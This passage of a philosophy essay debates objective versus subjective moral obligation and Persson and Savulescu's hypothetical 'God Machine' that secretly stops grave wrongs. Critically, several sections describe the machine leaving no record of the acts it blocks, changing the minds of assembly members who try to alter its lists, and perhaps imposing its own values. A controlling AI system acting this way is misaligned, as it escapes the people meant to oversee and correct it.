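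Zimmerman holds that, roughly, an agent ought to do whatever has the highest expected value on the available evidence. He argues from Jackson's original case, in which a conscientious doctor would deliberately prescribe the safe drug, knowing that another drug is better. A conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong, so prescribing the safe drug cannot be wrong in the sense that matters to her.

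Littlejohn suggests how someone who believes in the objective ought might reply. He imagines a student who he thinks ought to go into law but who is determined to study philosophy. He advises her to choose a highly ranked philosophy programme, the best option she is willing to take. Similarly, perhaps Jill ought to prescribe the safe drug only on the condition that she can't find out which drug is the cure. Littlejohn admits that the objectivist would still have to explain how such conditional obligations work.

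He also challenges Zimmerman with an example about a professor of statistics. The professor has two drugs, one that cures quickly and one that kills slowly. A doctor already has a safe drug that would help her patient, but the professor will tell her which of his drugs is the cure if she first solves a problem about a batch of widgets. In the batch, 40 per cent of the widgets come from Alphatown, where 3 per cent are defective, and 60 per cent come from Betaville, where 6 per cent are defective. She must work out how likely a defective widget is to have come from Betaville. If she gets it wrong, the professor will flip a mental coin to decide whether to tell her the truth about the drugs. She answers 75 per cent, and he names a drug.

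Littlejohn leaves the reader to calculate 0.036 ÷ (0.036 + 0.012), which is indeed 75 per cent, so her evidence establishes that the drug is the cure. But if she is bad at arithmetic and unsure of her answer, she should surely use the safe drug. So the evidence-relative ought can also be hard to discover. Zimmerman (2006) concedes in *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?* that there may be no very helpful answer to the question of what to do when you do not know what you ought to do.

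Peter Graham takes the other side in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*. In his main example, Chen is about to turn on a light to help Gomez look for her wallet. Chen has no way of knowing that somebody has wired the switch to a bomb that will kill twenty people. Graham defends the objectivist view that Chen acts wrongly but is not to blame, just as someone who takes your jacket from a cloakroom, mistaking it for their own identical one, infringes your rights without deserving your anger. On this view, Chen would even be blameworthy for refusing to turn on the light, because as far as she knows, she would be refusing to help for no reason. Graham finds none of the arguments against objectivism conclusive, but he allows that one of them might succeed.

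Zimmerman and Graham disagree about whether Chen acts wrongly, but both would very likely stop her from touching the switch if they knew about the bomb. So a controller can decide whether to stop her without settling their dispute.

The controller may have to judge Chen only by what she could have known, but it should use everything it knows to decide what to do itself, as any well-informed bystander would. Littlejohn makes a related point about advisers. If someone who knows which of Jill's drugs is the cure tells her that she should prescribe it, what he says seems true, even though she should play safe given her own evidence.

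Mason observes that people also switch between the two senses of "ought" afterwards. If Jill later discovers that John's blood type showed which drug would cure him, she may say that B would have been the right choice, because she wants to do better next time. John may say that she was right to prescribe A, because he wants doctors who don't gamble. Mason nevertheless thinks that what is right depends on what a reasonable person in the agent's position would believe, so John's use of "right" would be more accurate.

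### Stopping people who are not to blame

The English Court of Appeal considered a mistake like the father's in *R v Williams (Gladstone)* in 1983. Williams saw a man struggling with a youth in the street from a bus and got off to help the youth. The man had in fact caught the youth after a robbery. He falsely claimed to be a police officer but could not produce a warrant card, and Williams punched him in the scuffle that followed. The trial judge told the jury that Williams's mistake excused him only if it was reasonable. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, holding that an honest mistake was enough and that the reasonableness of the belief mattered only as evidence of whether Williams really held it.

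Harris's father could rely on the same rule if he used no more force than would have been reasonable had he been right. The bystander in the restaurant is in a weaker position because Lord Goff's principle about treating people who cannot consent requires him to act as a reasonable person would. A sincere but foolish belief that the man was choking might not protect him.

Whether an act is blameworthy and whether others may prevent it are separate questions. Williams was acquitted, but the man he punched did not have to let him do it. Lord Justice Ward, another of the judges in the case of Jodie and Mary, gave a more extreme example. If a six-year-old boy started shooting everyone in a school playground, he would be too young for the law to hold him responsible, but the law would allow somebody to kill him in defence of the other children.

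This makes sense of Persson and Savulescu's suggestion that the God Machine might also prevent grave acts that people would commit unintentionally. If it looked only for wicked intentions, it would ignore Chen, the father and the bystander. The father's case is the easiest for a mind-reading controller, because the daughter and her colleague both know they are rehearsing. Such a controller could also learn about Chen's bomb from the person who planted it, if that person is still alive and remembers it. The case of the man having a fit may need a fact-knowing controller, unless there is a doctor nearby whose knowledge a mind-reading controller could use.

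An act can also be blameworthy without being worth stopping. Mason imagines driving home late at night and speeding through a junction where a crash would probably kill somebody. In one version no other car is coming, though the driver cannot know this. A human police officer would have good reason to stop the car, but a controller that knows the facts knows the road is empty. Persson and Savulescu hold that interfering with freedom is justified only if it prevents something worse. If the controller stops the driver anyway, perhaps to discourage a bad habit, it needs some other justification.

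Jill's lucky guess is a similar case. A fact-knowing controller that stopped her from prescribing B because she was being reckless would deprive John of his cure. A controller that stopped only the fatal guesses would do more for her patients, but it would also change what Jill ought to do. Suppose she knows that the controller prevents doctors from killing patients by mistake. She writes "B" on her pad and sets out to prescribe it. If she does prescribe it, B cannot be the poison, so it must be the cure. If she finds herself prescribing something else, she can tell from the pad that the controller changed her mind, so C must be the cure.

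The machine would then be an excellent diagnostic test, and a guess that used to be reckless would be sensible. A bystander who was unsure whether a man was choking could start to cut, and rely on the machine to stop the cut if the man wasn't choking. This would be reasonable if the machine always worked, but extremely dangerous as a habit if it sometimes failed.

### When the result is a matter of chance

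A fact-knowing controller knows whether the passenger's windpipe is blocked, but it may not know whether the motorist's operation will succeed. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the state of the passenger's arteries and of the motorist's hand already fixes the result, and the controller could work it out. If some events are truly random, as many physicists believe radioactive decay is, two operations could be identical up to the first cut and only one of the passengers might survive.

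To decide whether to stop an act, the controller needs to know what would happen if it did not interfere. Knowing every fact might include knowing what will happen, though philosophers have argued since Aristotle about whether there are such facts when the future is still open. Even if there are, they would be of little use for preventing anything. If the controller foresees that the motorist will cut and the passenger will die, then both will happen, and the controller will not stop them.

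If the controller prevents an operation, the operation's result is like that of a coin toss that never happened. The sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina held that God knows what every free creature would do in any circumstances, and a follower might extend this view to coins. Other philosophers think there is no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed, only the fact that heads had an even chance. If they are right, a controller could know everything and still know only the chance that an operation it prevented would have succeeded.

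The objective ought then needs some adjustment, because what would actually be best may not be settled. It could be defined by objective chances, which do not depend on what anyone believes. Mason mentions that Graham Oddie and Peter Menzies have defended such a standard. It would suit a controller that knew the chances exactly, and it would allow the motorist to cut whenever cutting improved the passenger's chance of survival enough.

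Losing the ability to foresee each result would often make only a modest difference. In the invented figures used earlier for a blocked windpipe, 5 per cent of passengers survive without a cut and 60 per cent with one. A controller that knows only these chances should let all 100 such motorists operate, and about 60 passengers will live. A controller that foresaw every result would stop a motorist only if his passenger would live without the cut and die from it. At most 5 of the 100 would live without it, so perfect foresight saves at most 5 more lives. If the chances were instead 50 per cent without a cut and 51 per cent with one, it could save as many as 49. Foresight therefore matters most when the odds are roughly even, which is also when human rescuers are most in doubt.

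Risk also raises a problem for the God Machine's threshold, because Savulescu and Persson do not explain how the threshold applies to a small chance of enormous damage. Every long car journey carries some risk of killing a pedestrian. If the machine stopped any act that carried such a risk, it would have to stop nearly all driving. If it stopped only acts that were certain to kill, it would have to allow Russian roulette with an unwilling victim, at least if the spin of the cylinder were truly random. Its builders would need to set a level of risk between these extremes and consider the journey's purpose.

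### What a correct verdict permits

Suppose the controller is right that the father is about to severely injure an innocent man and should not. The controller still has to choose how to stop him, and the method matters morally. Persson and Savulescu's machine changes people's decisions or makes them forget. But a machine that can alter any mental state could presumably give the father the true belief that his daughter is rehearsing. He would then put the poker down for his own reasons, as he would if she had shouted this across the room.

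Sparrow, drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, helps to explain why this seems better. He argues that a teacher treats a pupil as somebody to whom she owes reasons, and who could in principle answer back and change her mind, whereas someone who alters another person's motives by biomedical means treats that person as an object to adjust. He thinks this difference matters even if both methods leave the brain in the same state. A true belief inserted by the machine falls short of advice because the father cannot question whoever gave it to him, but it does leave the decision to him. Inserting true beliefs would not stop a murderer who already knows all the facts.

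Harris prefers to let the father explain himself afterwards. A jury can hear what he saw and believed, a court can treat his fear for his daughter as mitigation, and a higher court can review the decision. This does little to help the actor, whose skull has been fractured. But besides respecting the father, trials have the important advantage of taking place after the act, when the court can examine what happened, hear the daughter's testimony and read the script.

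When the God Machine blocks an act, it leaves no evidence that it did so. Suppose that in one year it blocks 1,000 attacks, mistakenly blocks 10 rescues, and fails to block 5 murders. The murders leave bodies and suspects, and the public hears about them. The blocked rescues may leave bodies too, but of people who apparently choked or died in crashes. No coroner would suspect the machine, and the would-be rescuers believe they changed their own minds. The assembly that reviews the machine would therefore see only the murders it missed. If the assembly responded by making the machine stricter, there would be fewer murders and more deaths from blocked rescues, but the machine would appear to have improved.

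Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, compares such interventions with preventive detention, in which the state keeps someone locked up after his sentence ends because it expects him to offend again. The prisoner also can't prove that he would not have reoffended, but he knows that he is in prison and can ask a lawyer to challenge the prediction.

The machine's builders could reduce the problem by having it keep records and tell people afterwards what it had done. A panel might then compare the records with autopsies, and the motorist could argue that he had been about to save somebody's life. Such a review would restore part of what Harris wants. It would come too late for the passenger, as the father's trial comes too late for the actor, but it could help the next passenger.

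Harris complains that the machine would prevent people from learning from moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from lesser wrongs such as petty theft and tax evasion, and that some lessons do too much harm. They quote Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who describes how two parents tortured their little girl and asks why anyone should know good and evil if it takes such suffering. This reply is strong for torture but less convincing for the father, who has no wish to do evil and whose fault, if he has one, is jumping to conclusions. He would not learn to avoid that by evading tax, but he could learn it from nearly killing an innocent man, provided the machine let him remember it.

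### Power over people it leaves alone

Persson and Savulescu argue that somebody who chooses to stay in a room stays there freely, even if the door is locked without his knowledge. Harris replies with the example of a man whose passport officials have secretly cancelled. The man is proud of his passport and reassured by the thought that he could travel, and Harris finds it odd to think that the cancellation does him no harm as long as he stays at home.

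Sparrow makes a different objection, which does not depend on how many options people have lost. He draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who thinks being free means not being under anyone's domination. Pettit asks us to imagine a slave whose master could interfere in every part of his life but is benevolent and never does. Most people would say the slave is not free, because he lives as he likes only with his master's permission. Sparrow thinks everybody is in this position under the God Machine. It uses its power only against grave wrongs, but it could use the same techniques to control people in any way. He concludes that it removes everyone's freedom altogether, including that of people who never think of doing anything wrong.

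In a 2016 article, Persson and Savulescu answer Harris, who had compared living under the machine to selling oneself into slavery. They point out that laws restrict people too, and that citizens of decent states are not slaves. The machine goes further than the law, because it makes grave wrongs impossible instead of punishing them, but they think the horror of those wrongs justifies this, since the value of being free to torture a child is tiny compared with what the child suffers.

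The comparison with law does not fully answer Sparrow. Pettit also thinks that laws need not dominate people, but only if those people can contest them and have some control over them. The assembly would give citizens some control, but Persson and Savulescu want the machine to change the minds of members who try to alter its permanent lists, so the assembly would be under the machine's power on those matters.

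They also observe that billions of people are comfortable with a God who could control them in the same way, and claim that nobody accuses God of invading their privacy. But the writer Christopher Hitchens did, and he compared God to a dictator who could convict people of thoughtcrime. Believers may reply that they trust God's goodness, though this would not satisfy Pettit, because the slave in his example can also trust his master.

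The argument about victims is a better answer. Sparrow accepts that preventing terrible harms might justify the machine all things considered, even though it took away people's freedom. He could hardly deny that the machine would end some domination as well as create it. A woman whose violent husband might kill her is in his power even in the weeks when he is kind to her. The God Machine would end that power and replace it with its own. She might reasonably prefer this, since the machine has so far never interfered with how she spends her evenings.

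It also matters who holds the power. Pugh classes Sparrow's objection as relational, meaning that people lose their freedom only when another agent controls them. If a harmless virus made everyone incapable of murder, nobody would be anyone's slave. A machine that could only block a fixed set of acts, and that nobody could reprogram, would be rather like the virus. But Savulescu and Persson's machine teaches and develops itself, and Harris worries that it might decide that the pleasures of sight lead people to sin, and arrange for all future children to be blind.

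Sparrow is more concerned with the people who would build an imperfect God Machine than with a perfect one. He asks why we should trust human beings with a device for altering motives if they are too wicked or foolish to manage the technology they already have. A government could use the device to make people docile, which would probably be easier than making them good. This is an objection to trying to build the machine, so it doesn't apply to an omniscient God, who would not need to be built.

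### People who risk their own lives

Savulescu and Persson justify interference by the interests of the victim, but when Rogozov removed his own appendix in Antarctica, the only possible victim was Rogozov himself. Sparrow notes that they appeal to John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which permits restrictions on liberty to prevent harm to others. Mill held that a person's own good was not a sufficient reason to interfere with him. Under Mill's principle, a controller should leave Rogozov alone. It should also leave Dr Kane alone, even though another surgeon could probably have operated on him.

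Mistakes complicate this. Suppose Rogozov had only had a severe stomach upset and was about to take out a healthy appendix. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill considers a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an official may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. But when harm is possible but not certain, Mill thinks others should just warn the man and let him decide whether the risk is worth taking.

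By this standard, a controller that knew the facts would be justified in stopping Rogozov from removing a healthy appendix, because he did not want to do that, though telling him the truth would be better. It would not be justified in stopping him from removing a diseased one merely because he had a poor chance of surviving, since he understood the danger better than almost anyone. A controller that cannot speak to people would struggle to follow Mill's advice about warnings.

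Harris suspects that the God Machine would not be so restrained. He writes that many seriously ill people hoard painkillers so that they can end their lives if they need to, and that secretly replacing the tablets with sugar pills is just the sort of thing the machine would do. Persson and Savulescu's black list covers only people who do not consent, which suggests that they would leave such patients alone. But their threshold refers to the interests of any sentient being, which includes the patient.

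Ramírez Pérez put her baby at risk as well as herself, so a controller could not simply apply Mill's principle and leave her alone. But the baby's involvement is not automatically a reason to stop her. On the invented figures used earlier, operating raised the baby's chance of survival from 10 to 60 per cent. A controller that stopped her for her own safety would take away most of the baby's chance of survival, against her will, to protect her from a risk she had chosen to take.

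If her labour had not been obstructed and the baby would have arrived safely within the hour, a controller would have had good reason to stop her, for her sake and the baby's. She wanted a living child and did not want to cut herself open needlessly, just as Mill's traveller did not want to fall into the river. The mistake would not have been her fault, and the kindest way to prevent it would have been to tell her that the baby was coming.

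The hardest case is a woman in agony who operates on herself mainly to end the labour, when her baby would have a better chance if she waited. Some of the eight women in Szabó and Brockington's review may have been in this position. Such a woman imposes a risk on her baby, who cannot consent, and a controller might have to prevent acts of that kind. But preventing the operation would mean making her endure the pain, perhaps for many more hours, and the controller could do nothing to bring a midwife.
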